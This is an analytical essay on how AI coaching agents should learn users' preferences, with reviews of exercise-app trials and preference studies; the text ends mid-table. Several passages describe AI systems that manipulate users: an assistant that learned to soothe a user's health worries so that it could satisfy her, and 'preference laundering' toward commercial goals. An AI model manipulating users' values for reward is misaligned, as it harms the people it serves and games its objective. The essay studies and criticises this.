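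Experiments have shown that talking with a chatbot can shift people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a persuasive chatbot made some people's moral judgements stricter and others' more lenient, as intended, and the change lasted for 14 days. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people's priorities shifted temporarily towards personal concerns after they interacted with language models.

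These human experiments show that a chatbot can change what people value, and the simulations show that training can reward a system for manipulating its users. None of these studies shows both in the same deployed product. Two weeks is also short compared with the months an agent might spend coaching Ana. Still, it would be unwise to train her agent on her satisfaction and assume that it won't change her goals.

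### Health apps and manipulation

An agent can serve Ana badly by accident, but a company can also profit from changing what she wants. The philosopher Marijn Sax argues that commercial health apps risk manipulating their users for this reason. People use these apps because they want to be healthier, but the companies use data on their behaviour to keep adjusting the apps to increase engagement and sales. A company can then use people's wish to be healthy to keep them using the app and paying for it.

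Personal data makes the problem worse. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a system that understands a user's biases and emotional weak points could tailor its persuasion to her. It could also gradually move her preferences in a commercially valuable direction, which the paper calls "preference laundering". The system would then appear to serve her wishes even though it had shaped them. The paper infers these risks from what such systems can do and does not measure how often they do it.

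Ana's agent might learn that she feels most guilty on the morning after a skipped run. It could use that to suggest an easy session for the evening, or to sell her a premium plan. Both uses rely on the same data, so the objection is more to what the company optimises than to the data itself. If Ana stops opening the app because running has become a habit, a company that measures success by daily use will count her as a lost customer, and may have its agent find another problem for her to work on.

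Some critics say that influence must be hidden to be manipulative. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, disagree, because people can know that someone is manipulating them and even how. They suggest that manipulation means deliberately changing another person's preferences without her permission, in a way that reduces her autonomy. This definition fits commercial apps well, since a notice deep in the terms of service doesn't amount to permission. It is harder to apply to the second Alice's assistant, which learned to soothe her without anyone having planned it. But if its developers discover this and keep the assistant running, they can hardly call the influence accidental.

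### Wishes about one's own wishes

Ashton and Franklin think that we can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones only by asking about people's meta-preferences, or what they want to want. Someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself. The penalty in the 2022 recommender simulation doesn't account for meta-preferences. If it were applied to Ana's agent, it would penalize the agent for helping her come to enjoy running, even though she wants that change.

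They propose asking for consent before a change, much as film ratings let viewers decide what to watch. This works fairly well for the first Alice. When she asks for fast food, the assistant can ask whether she still wants to be someone who eats healthily. If she does, the burger is a guilty pleasure, and the assistant can remind her of her request. If she doesn't, the plan needs changing. However, Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, so a vague wish to eat better needn't restrict what Alice eats at her birthday dinner.

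The second Alice is a harder case for the test. She wants fast food and is content to want it, so she passes, but only because the assistant also changed her meta-preference. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could do this. They argue that meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how easily a system could shift them.

One response is to look at how the change came about. Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for people's wishes about what may alter their preferences. Alice might welcome a cooking course or new medical information, but not reassurance chosen because it makes her easier to please. This test works if someone asks Alice before the reassurance starts, so the agent has to be able to foresee its own influence and describe it honestly.

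*Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, applies a related test after the event. A change of values doesn't count as a distortion if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the resulting values are her own. This is a sensible way to sort conversations, but the satisfied Alice may also feel that her new values are her own, so the test has to depend mainly on whether she really reflected.

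### Endorsement on reflection

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence people and propose five limits on how they do it. The second Alice passes the two that depend most on how she feels:

| Limit | What it requires | Verdict on the second Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her short-term wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | Passes, because she no longer feels torn |
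| Reflective endorsement | Judged by her final preferences, she doesn't regret what happened | Passes, because she is satisfied |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to a chosen baseline | Fails if the baseline is life without the assistant and the limit is tight |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual beliefs don't become less accurate | Fails if she now underestimates the risk to her health |
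| Empowerment under uncertainty | While the agent is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open | Probably fails, because worse health would limit her |

Reflective endorsement has the same flaw as final reward, since it lets the person the agent has influenced most make the final judgment. Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead. Epistemic integrity is the most useful limit here. Soothing Alice works by making a real danger seem smaller, and a doctor could check that without deciding what she ought to value.

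Bounded influence is awkward for behaviour support because it adds up, over time, the gap between the person's expected preferences with the agent and under the baseline. Suppose Ana's liking for running would stay at 2 out of 10 without the agent, but rises by half a point a week to 6 with its help. The gaps over these eight weeks add up to 18. If her liking then stays at 6, every further week adds another 4, and the total after a year is 194. Any fixed budget will eventually run out, even though the agent stopped changing her after eight weeks. The second part of the limit is meant to control speed, but it caps the size of the gap rather than how much the gap grows each week.

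A different baseline would help. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, and Ana's agent could similarly be compared with a good running coach. If the coach would also have brought her to 6, the gap is zero. But the designer must then say what a good coach would do, which is much of what the limit was meant to determine. Kanwal and Tran present their limits as one possible set and leave open how to measure them. They also warn that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where existing habits do harm, as in addiction.

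### Advance commitments

Alice foresaw that she would ask for fast food, so in her first request she told the assistant to refuse. This advance commitment protects her from both her own temptation and the assistant's influence. If the assistant soothes her worries to make her easier to satisfy, it breaks an instruction she gave before it could influence her, even if she ends up content.

The problem with a commitment is that it is a small case of reward lock-in, even though Alice chose it herself. If the agent took her request to refuse any future order literally, it would still refuse after she had recovered, or on an evening when nothing else was open. Alice was also worried about her health when she made the request, and worry can distort a decision as much as hunger can.

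A commitment is easier to justify when it covers one kind of choice, has an end date, and includes a way out that the user agreed to at the start. Alice could ask the assistant to refuse fast food for a month, allow one exception a week, and review the plan with her using her doctor's latest advice. If she asks for a burger on the first Tuesday, the assistant can offer her that week's exception. If she wants to end the plan, it can let her do so at the review, or sooner if waiting would harm her.

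Ana could make a similar arrangement when she signs up. She might let the agent use reminders, company and easier sessions to help her enjoy running, but forbid it to use guilt. She could also set dates for it to ask whether she still wants this change. The developers would have to make sure the agent isn't rewarded when she says yes, because otherwise it would have a reason to spend the weeks before each review trying to influence her answer.

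## Using behavioural data once the goal is given

Ana asked the agent for help with running, so it no longer has to infer from the record of her evenings whether she wants to run. It can use that record to learn which kind of help gets her out of the house, and when. Most support agents that learn from data work this way. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven earlier studies, and in all of them the researchers chose the outcome beforehand, such as steps walked or pills taken.

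### Ends and means

An agent that had inferred a value of −1.1 for each run would stop sending a reminder that raises Ana's chance of running from 25% to 40%. If the designer instead sets the value of a run at 1, because running is the goal she gave, then with the same data the reminder raises the expected value of an evening from 0.25 to 0.40, and the agent keeps sending it.

Learning the means also avoids much of the identifiability problem. The agent can randomly decide each evening whether to send a reminder, then compare how often Ana runs on evenings with and without one. Because the choice is random, any lasting difference must come from the reminders. The agent doesn't need to know whether Ana stays in because of dislike, present bias or habit.

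Even so, one person provides little data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 40%, the agent would need about 150 evenings with a reminder and 150 without, which is more than a year of weekdays. Designers therefore start from other users' responses and adjust for the individual as her data come in. That seems reasonable for a question like whether reminders work in the rain, but it is much less clear that other people's wishes should be used in place of Ana's.

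Even inverse reinforcement learning can serve this purpose. Lee and colleagues' list includes a pilot that used it to set daily step goals for 13 Berkeley students. Each week, the system used a student's past step counts to predict future ones, then chose goals for the next seven days to make the lowest predicted daily count as high as possible.

### HeartSteps, one decision at a time

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive people to walk. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe the algorithm in its second version, which they designed for a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was slightly high. Five times a day, at times the user has chosen, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion for a short walk:

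1. It reads the state. This includes the user's location, the temperature, her steps in the last 30 minutes and the day before, and a "dosage" that measures how many suggestions she has had lately. If she seems to be driving, it sends nothing.
2. It estimates how much a suggestion would increase her walking now, and how much it would reduce the effect of later suggestions by adding to her fatigue.
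3. It sends the suggestion with a probability equal to the chance that the immediate benefit exceeds the later cost. This probability never goes below 10% or above 80%, so the algorithm keeps learning.
4. Half an hour later, it records the reward, which is the logarithm of the number of steps she has taken since the decision.
5. At night, it uses the day's results to update its estimates for the next day.

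Choosing at random in proportion to one's current beliefs is called Thompson sampling. Suppose the algorithm expects a suggestion to raise the reward by 0.1, or about 10% more steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its decision then depends on the estimated cost of tiring the user:

| Later cost of a suggestion | Chance that the benefit is greater | Probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 80%, the upper limit |
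| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 10%, the lower limit |

At each decision time, the dosage is multiplied by 0.95 and increases by 1 if the user has received any suggestion since the previous decision time. The dosage approaches 20 for a user who receives a suggestion every time. If the suggestions stop, the dosage halves in just under three days. Liao and colleagues chose this measure after the first version of HeartSteps, in which suggestions worked less well on people who had recently received many.

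The nightly update uses "action centring" to separate the effect of a suggestion from everything else that affects how much the user walks. If the algorithm had a 30% chance of sending a suggestion, it counts a sent one as 0.7 and an unsent one as −0.3. It can then be quite wrong about the user's usual walking and still estimate the effect without bias, as long as it models the effect itself correctly. Inferring rewards has no comparable protection, since a small error about a person's discount rate can make the inferred rewards badly wrong.

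### From eight users to thousands

Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated users based on 37 people from the earlier study. For 29 of them, it collected more reward than a simpler method that considered only the next half hour and had no action centring. Of the first eight people to use the algorithm in the trial, seven walked more after the decision times than they had in their first week, before they had the app. The average increase was 125 steps per half hour. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of this increase came from the algorithm.

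The researchers examined two users more closely. For one, the estimated effect of suggestions fell below zero, but the algorithm still sent them 20% to 40% of the time. The other responded well at first and began to lose interest around 10 July, but the algorithm didn't start sending fewer suggestions until 16 July. It had learned that people grow tired of prompts, but it reacted too slowly, and the researchers began revising it.

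Other early trials were also small, with between 13 and 220 participants in the studies on Lee and colleagues' list. *A Reinforcement Learning System to Encourage Physical Activity in Diabetes Patients* (2016) reports that patients walked longer and faster when an algorithm chose their messages.

Lee and colleagues' own trial, PEARL, was far larger. In 2024 they randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States to four groups for 60 days. One group received no messages. The others received messages from the same collection of 155, chosen at random, by fixed rules based on a survey about what kept the person from being active, or by reinforcement learning. These are the differences in daily steps between the reinforcement learning group and the others, after allowing for how much each group walked before the trial:

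| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 |
| Messages based on the survey | +238 | +135 |

All three differences were statistically significant in the first month. In the second month, only the comparison with no messages was significant. It wasn't one of the trial's four primary comparisons, and none of those reached significance after correction for multiple tests. An extra 210 steps is about two minutes of walking, which is a small benefit for one person, though it costs almost nothing to offer to millions.

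Which message people got seems to have mattered more than whether they got one. People who got random or survey-based messages walked hardly more than those who got none. In the first month, at least, choosing messages based on people's behaviour worked better than asking them what was stopping them. But the survey was given only once while the algorithm kept adapting, so the trial doesn't show how well an agent would do if it asked again every week.

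The group without messages also walked about 430 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial. The season, or knowing that someone was counting their steps, may explain this. A similar rise could explain part of the increase in the HeartSteps pilot.

Lee and colleagues also analysed only 7,711 of PEARL's participants, or 57% of those they had randomised. They excluded people who had walked too much before the trial to qualify and people with too few days of step data. They kept 59% of the reinforcement learning group and 55% of the group without messages, so the groups may no longer have been quite comparable. The results would also leave out someone who took off her Fitbit because the messages annoyed her.

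### Which number should the agent increase?

Once the goal is fixed, designers still have to choose what to reward. The behaviour that the system counts is nearly the same as the goal when a user takes medicine, but the two can differ a lot with exercise. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), the reward in HeartSteps could be based on the steps people take later, how they feel about activity, or their use of the app. A Dublin trial listed by Lee and colleagues used people's satisfaction after each exercise session as the reward.

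Suppose that Ana's agent can help in one of three ways, with these effects:

| Help | Extra steps in the next half hour | Minutes in the app | Extra runs a week, three months after the help ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk round the block now" | 400 | 1 | 0 |
| A league table of local runners | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| Arranging a regular run with Leila | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The figures are invented, but an agent would choose a different kind of help for each column. An agent rewarded for steps in the next half hour may also get credit for a walk that Ana would have taken an hour later anyway. If she goes round the block at five and then feels she can skip her run, the agent still records a success. The designer has to decide which of these results serves her goal, and can't work that out from her past behaviour. This is still a question about what she values, but it is a narrower one that she could help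 to answer.

### What use of an app means

Designers often measure engagement, or how much people use a product. More engagement can leave users of content platforms worse off, but a support agent usually can't help people who don't use it at all. For example, someone who never sees her step count can't respond to it. In *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions*, Karapanos and Gouveia (2026) compare three of their own projects, which treated engagement differently.

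In the first, Habito, they studied whether and how people kept using an activity tracker. Only 38% used it for more than a week. About half of those who wanted to change but had no plan yet used it that long, compared with 20% of those who were already changing or keeping up a change. Chen reserves the word "support" for this second group. Between 60% and 70% of sessions were glances, typically lasting five seconds. People waited longer before looking again as they got closer to their daily goal, so an agent rewarded for visits would earn more reward when its user was further behind.

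The second project designed for glances as the form of engagement and measured what people did after each one. Twelve people tried four watch displays for a month and looked at their watches 107 times a day on average. With one display, they were more likely to start a walk after seeing that they had been inactive for the past hour. They used one display, possibly the same one, less than the other three and also took fewer daily steps with it, so engagement and activity can go together.

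In the third project, Mikro, people set themselves tiny goals, such as walking 300 metres in the next ten minutes. They started walking within a minute of setting 29% of the ten-minute goals, compared with 9% to 14% of longer ones. This measure is closest to the behaviour itself, but someone who sets a ten-minute goal may already have been about to go out.

People who fall behind sometimes check less often. Silacci, Caon and Cherubini (*When motivation can be more than a message*, 2025) interviewed 12 users of an app that ranked teammates by their steps. Some hid the app or avoided the ranking when they were doing badly. If Ana stops opening her agent, she may have formed a running habit, or she may feel guilty. The agent would have to look at her runs or ask her to know which.

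### Measuring a habit

To find out whether someone can manage without help, researchers have to take the help away. Fang, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Habit Formation in Pre-Meal Photo Capture*, did this with 54 people who wanted to photograph their meals before eating. For two weeks, participants received support through prompts, reminders of past success or encouragement from others. They then went a week without support, and 50 of them continued for two more weeks with it.

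Participants photographed 63.9% of 4,945 main meals in time, and the rate broadly held up during the week without support. Their sense that the action had become automatic grew mainly in the first two weeks. Later they used the app's features less but still valued having them available. All the groups received support at first, so the study can't show how many photographs people would have taken without any. The results may also not apply to a habit like running, because a photograph takes seconds and a run takes much of an evening.

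Fang and colleagues treat doing something often and doing it out of habit as separate goals. They cite an earlier experiment in which reminders led people to repeat an action without clearly making it more automatic. With Ana's agreement, her agent could stop its reminders for two weeks in July to test whether running has become a habit. An agent rewarded only for runs would have no reason to try this, because Ana might run less without the reminders.

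### Rewarding how people feel about exercise

*Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second version of HeartSteps aimed to increase people's step counts, but that recent evidence links lasting activity more closely to how people feel about it than to short bursts. For the next version, the researchers plan to use those feelings as the outcome instead of steps, and to pair walking suggestions with something pleasant.

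*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm for such a trial, ADAPT, which is due to start in autumn 2026. The trial will have 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients, about half of whom will use the algorithm for 36 weeks. Twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, the algorithm will decide whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is each patient's answers to a weekly survey on how being active feels. If a patient doesn't complete the survey, the algorithm estimates the score from steps and other records, so the patient's own view remains the target even when behavioural data fill a gap.

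This reward is closer to the goal but much harder to learn from. HeartSteps could collect up to 450 rewards from one person in 90 days, whereas ADAPT will collect about 36 in 36 weeks, each reflecting 12 decisions. The algorithm has to work out which suggestions helped and also allow for delayed harm. Badly timed suggestions may make the app seem less useful, which would affect how the patient feels about activity only in the following weeks.

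Liu and colleagues worked with experts to draw a diagram of these causes and effects, and used it to design two aids. One adds a bonus when the app's perceived usefulness rises and takes the bonus back when usefulness falls. The bonus has the same self-cancelling form as the points for putting on running shoes, so in theory it speeds up learning without changing the best policy. The other aid divides each week's score among the 12 decisions, according to what happened after each one.

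The researchers tested several versions on simulated patients based on 28 people from an earlier trial. The standard version did no better than randomly sending suggestions half of the time. Only the version with both aids did better, and only slightly unless the researchers gave the suggestions a stronger effect than in the main simulation. Versions did better when they gave more weight to later results. With a weekly discount factor of 0.5, a result four weeks away counts for 6% of its full value, compared with 66% at a factor of 0.9.

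These results are a reason to run the trial, but they don't show that the algorithm will help patients. The simulation relies on much the same diagram as the algorithm, so it might not expose a mistake in the diagram. Feelings are also an incomplete measure of success. A patient might enjoy activity more because she has switched to shorter walks, which may or may not suit her recovery.

### Coaches built on language models

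A coach built on a language model can ask about a user's life and write its own messages. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) built such a coach and compared it with a version of the same app without the language model. Both versions offered goals, plans, activity tracking and notifications. The full version added a chatbot, Beebo, which used what people told it to personalise the other features. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to use one of the versions for four weeks.

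People with the chatbot spent more than five times as long in the app as people without it. They reported stronger beliefs that their activity was good for them, more enjoyment, and more kindness towards themselves when they missed a goal. Their plans were more varied, and they completed slightly more of them. Both groups became more active, and the number of people reaching the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled, but the chatbot had no clear added effect on activity.

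The chatbot greatly increased app use but had no visible further effect on exercise. Jörke and colleagues suggest that it may change attitudes that matter for keeping up activity later. This is plausible and fits the reasoning behind ADAPT, but four weeks is too short to test it. They didn't design the study to establish a difference in activity, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Because everyone had an app, the study also can't show how much either version contributed to the increase in activity.

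*When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial of AI as an exercise partner instead of a coach. For six months, 280 people exercised alone, with a human partner, or with a language model that had either a human-looking or a cyborg avatar. The researchers expected people with any partner to increase their steps more than people exercising alone, and those with an AI partner to keep more of the increase after the support ended than those with a human partner.

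The researchers' main conclusion is that human partners gave people a stronger sense of being with someone and motivated them through comparison and accountability. AI partners encouraged people more steadily and formed a more reliable working alliance, a sense of cooperating on a shared task. A good alliance may help people keep exercising, but it is not evidence that they walked more. The researchers favour combining human and AI partners. For Ana, this might mean an agent that helps her and Leila find a time to run, and encourages her when Leila can't come.

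Language models also make it harder to control how an agent pursues its goal. In PEARL, the algorithm could choose only from 155 messages that people had prepared. A language model writes its own messages, so its designers have to check what it might say. Jörke and colleagues had four experts try to provoke unsafe replies from their coach and built a set of 600 examples to test its safety filters.

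Such checks would matter even more if developers trained the model on how much its users exercised. If messages that made people feel guilty led to more runs, a reward based on runs would favour those messages. Ana ruled out guilt when she signed up. To respect that, the developers would have to block such messages, even though she might run less often as a result.

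## How well stated and observed preferences perform in tests

An agent that asks Ana what she wants depends on how well she can answer. Recent experiments suggest that people describe their own preferences rather badly, and that an AI system can sometimes learn more from a few of their choices. These experiments are the strongest evidence for relying on behavioural data, but most of them treat people's later choices as the right answer.

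### Lottery choices and written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked people in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a sure prize or a chance of a larger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write well. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves. The analysis covers 267 people.

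For each person, one agent received the 13 earlier choices and another received the written instructions. Both agents used the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then checked how many of the new choices each agent predicted:

| What the agent had | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
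| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75% correctly. The 3-point advantage of choices over instructions is statistically reliable but small, about four more correct predictions for every ten people, each of whom made 13 choices. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs that test for known departures from economic theory. The agent learned less from easy pairs because nearly everyone chooses the same way on them.

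People's instructions seem to have left out useful information. Claude's versions were more than six times as long and mentioned expected value much more often. Words can therefore convey almost everything that the choices do, but most people didn't find the right ones. (Instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, worked no better than people's own.)

Choices outperformed instructions by the most for people who departed from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. Such a person might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The theory rules this out because the second pair of options only divides both chances by four. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such departures in each person's choices. For people with none, choices and instructions worked about equally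 well. Each departure lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices and by 4.1 points for the agent given the instructions.

Ellis and Huang also report large differences between individuals. The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the instructions did better for 28%, and they tied for 27%. Much of this variation could be luck. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the new choices, or roughly three per person, and a 3-point lead means the agent with the choices was right in about 56% of those disagreements. If it had this same advantage for everyone, chance alone would produce a split of roughly 47%, 31% and 22%.

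Luck also weakens the finding that people misjudge which agent to trust. Excluding ties, 56% of participants delegated to the agent that turned out to be more accurate, which is not reliably better than guessing. But about three questions decided which agent was more accurate, so even someone with excellent self-knowledge would often pick the wrong one. The evidence about people's beliefs is stronger, because those who delegated to the agent with their instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse.

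### Help with writing emails

People may also be wrong about why they want something. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 office workers pairs of invented emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. The participants then ranked these four factors by importance.

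People ranked urgency first, but it had no overall relation to the 750 choices. Effort had the strongest relation. A rule that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on the choices themselves. Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from what users do instead of asking them to fill in a settings page.

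This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but the rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%. The weights based on choices had an advantage because they came from the choices the researchers were trying to explain. The "behaviour" was also hypothetical, because nobody had to answer the emails.

When people explained each choice as they made it, they mentioned urgency about 20% of the time, but 66% of them mentioned it when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember and that urgency is a more respectable reason for wanting help than avoiding effort. Ana might blame late meetings for a bad month because she remembers the evenings with meetings best. Her agent would probably learn more by asking her why on the evening she skips a run than by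 asking at the end of the month.

### General priorities and concrete requests

How well stated preferences work also depends on what a designer asks about. PRISM is a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated the importance of seven qualities of AI replies, such as being factual, creative or safe, and then rated actual replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 participants.

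The text feature most strongly related to the ratings was length, which the survey hadn't asked about. Among replies to the same prompt, with other features held equal, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. People's stated priorities poorly predicted which text features they rewarded. On average, people who said they cared more about a quality gave no more weight to the feature meant to measure it.

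Some of those measures were crude, however. The one for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people did give higher ratings to models known for the qualities they had said they cared about. Their stated preferences were therefore informative, even though a program could not easily measure those qualities.

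Concrete requests were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. If Ana says she wants a supportive coach, her agent learns little about how to write to her, but it can act right away on a request for messages of no more than two lines.

Observing people worked hardly better than asking them in this dataset. A model based on everybody's ratings ordered 65.8% of reply pairs correctly. Adding a person's written feedback from other conversations improved this by 0.13 percentage points, while adding feature weights learned from that person's other ratings didn't improve it at all. A better model of people in general added 1.11 points. People differed in lasting ways, but half had six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate an individual's tastes.

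### When the prediction is a lapse

All three studies measure a method by how well it predicts people's choices or ratings. This makes behaviour the standard, so when a person's words and choices disagree, the test counts the words as wrong. That is reasonable when the person is content with how they choose, but not when they have asked for help to choose differently.

Suppose two programs predict Ana's next 20 evenings. One predicts from her record that she will always stay in, and the other predicts from her request that she will always run. If she runs on 5 evenings again, the first scores 75% and the second 25%. A program that scored 100% would have predicted all 15 lapses. An agent could use those predictions to arrange company for her on the difficult evenings, but if it treated them as her wishes, it would cancel her runs on those evenings.

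The measure can also penalise an agent for succeeding. If Ana's agent helps her run on 12 evenings out of 20, the accuracy of the program that always predicts an evening at home drops from 75% to 40%. Ellis and Huang recognise part of this problem, noting that present bias could make stated and revealed preferences diverge, and that researchers might then not know which to test an agent against.

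Some of the findings hold despite this objection. Where Ana is happy with her own choices, as she may be about routes or the time of day, a few of those choices can save her a long explanation. The PRISM result about length also holds, because people's requests and ratings agreed, so nobody has to decide which was right. The difference between what Lai's participants said at the time and what they said afterwards holds too, since the comparison is between two sets of statements.

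The ranking of choices above instructions does not hold for people who want to change. Even with lotteries, someone's instructions may describe how she would like to choose rather than how she does. When Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, first saw a lottery problem of this kind, he made choices that his theory forbids, and decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Instructions based on his theory would have predicted those first choices badly, but he would have preferred an agent that followed the instructions.

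Lai and colleagues' advice to learn from behaviour has the same weakness. A student trying to write better may most want AI help with the hardest emails, which are the ones she most needs to practise on. If predicting choices is the wrong test, the claim that people delegate to the wrong agent also fails, because it relies on that test to identify the wrong agent.

### Tests based on what people say they value

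Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used people's own statements as the standard. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highest, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

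Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a simple list of recent tweets. But users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The algorithm also selected angrier tweets, and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Engagement was therefore some evidence of what people wanted, but it was misleading about politics, where people react to things they would rather not see.

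Milli and colleagues also simulated a list that ranked the same tweets by the users' answers. It was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Tweets attacking that side were about as common as before. The users' answers were used both to build this list and to measure how much they wanted it, which gave it the same advantage that prediction tests give to behaviour. Similarly, if Ana judged an agent only by her sign-up request, it would get full marks for pressing her to run five times a week, even if the plan was too hard.

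The standard can also be a person's general values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values that a language model identified in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Of these posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with their values, with a correlation of −0.15. This correlation was clearly negative for Democrats but close to zero for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

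Likes and reposts also fitted people's values, but replies fitted them much less well, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting could explain the mismatch, but they haven't tested this in an experiment, and only 149 participants supplied data on individual engagement. If they are right, Ana's agent has another reason to give her Sunday bookings more weight than a reminder she dismisses at six in the evening.

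### Using both kinds of evidence

A disagreement between words and choices can itself be informative. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that every option has a lasting value and a momentary appeal, and that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose that lasting value has a weight of 0.3 in Ana's choices and 0.7 in her ratings, with momentary appeal making up the rest:

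| | Lasting value | Momentary appeal | Score when she chooses | Score when she rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Staying in | 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

She chooses the sofa but gives running the higher rating. A designer who knew the weights could calculate the lasting values from the two scores. The method fails if her ratings are as impulsive as her choices, which may be the case with a quick thumbs-up.

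Recommending something a person values doesn't help if they don't take it up. One of the researchers ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned it unwatched four months later. The method also considers how likely a person is to choose each option and what she would do otherwise. For example, a hard session might be worth 10 to Ana, an easy jog 5, and an evening without either 0. If she would accept the hard session one time in ten and the jog half the time, the jog is the better suggestion, with an expected value of 2.5 against 1. In simulations and on a dataset of film ratings, the method did better than methods that ignore temptation, but neither test followed people who had received its recommendations.

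Companies more often combine stated and observed preferences by asking some users a survey question and training a model to predict everyone else's answers from their behaviour. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), this is common in industry, though researchers have discussed it little. Behaviour is used only as evidence of what a person would say. The predictions can drift from people's real answers, so the company has to keep surveying users. It also has to check who replies, since users who ignore a survey may be less satisfied than those who answer it.

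A conversation can also help people to work out what they think before a system learns from them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a personal reward model this way:

1. The user looks at a few examples of an agent's behaviour and explains whether each one is, say, respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features she is using to decide, and suggests others she might consider.
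3. She responds, and can revise her earlier answers if she has changed her mind.
4. The model asks her about the example it is least sure of.
5. It then judges new examples, using the whole conversation as its guide.

In a study with 21 people and a simple apple-picking game, models built using a reflective dialogue matched 68% of each person's later judgements of respectful behaviour, compared with 59% for a version without the dialogue. The scoring corrects for one answer being more common than the other. A small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own judgements also reached 59%. With nine people and moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, the models scored 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but a network trained on 30 judgements reached 79%. Dialogue seems most useful when people differ a lot and there is little data about each of them.

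The test still measures agreement with the person's own judgements, but she makes them after having time to think. This suits Ana better than a test based on her tired evenings. However, several participants changed their idea of respect because of the model's suggestions, so some of the improvement may come from the conversation changing the judgements used in the test.

Finally, a designer could give a language model both the words and the record. When Ellis and Huang did this with the lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of the cases where the two implied different choices, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. If Ana's agent worked like this, switching model suppliers could change how often it followed her request over her record, without anyone having decided this.

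### An experiment on goals reached

None of these tests shows which source of evidence would best help someone change. To find out, researchers could recruit people who have decided to exercise more and randomly assign them to four versions of the same agent:

| | The agent learns from the record which help to give | The agent asks which help to give |
|---|---|---|
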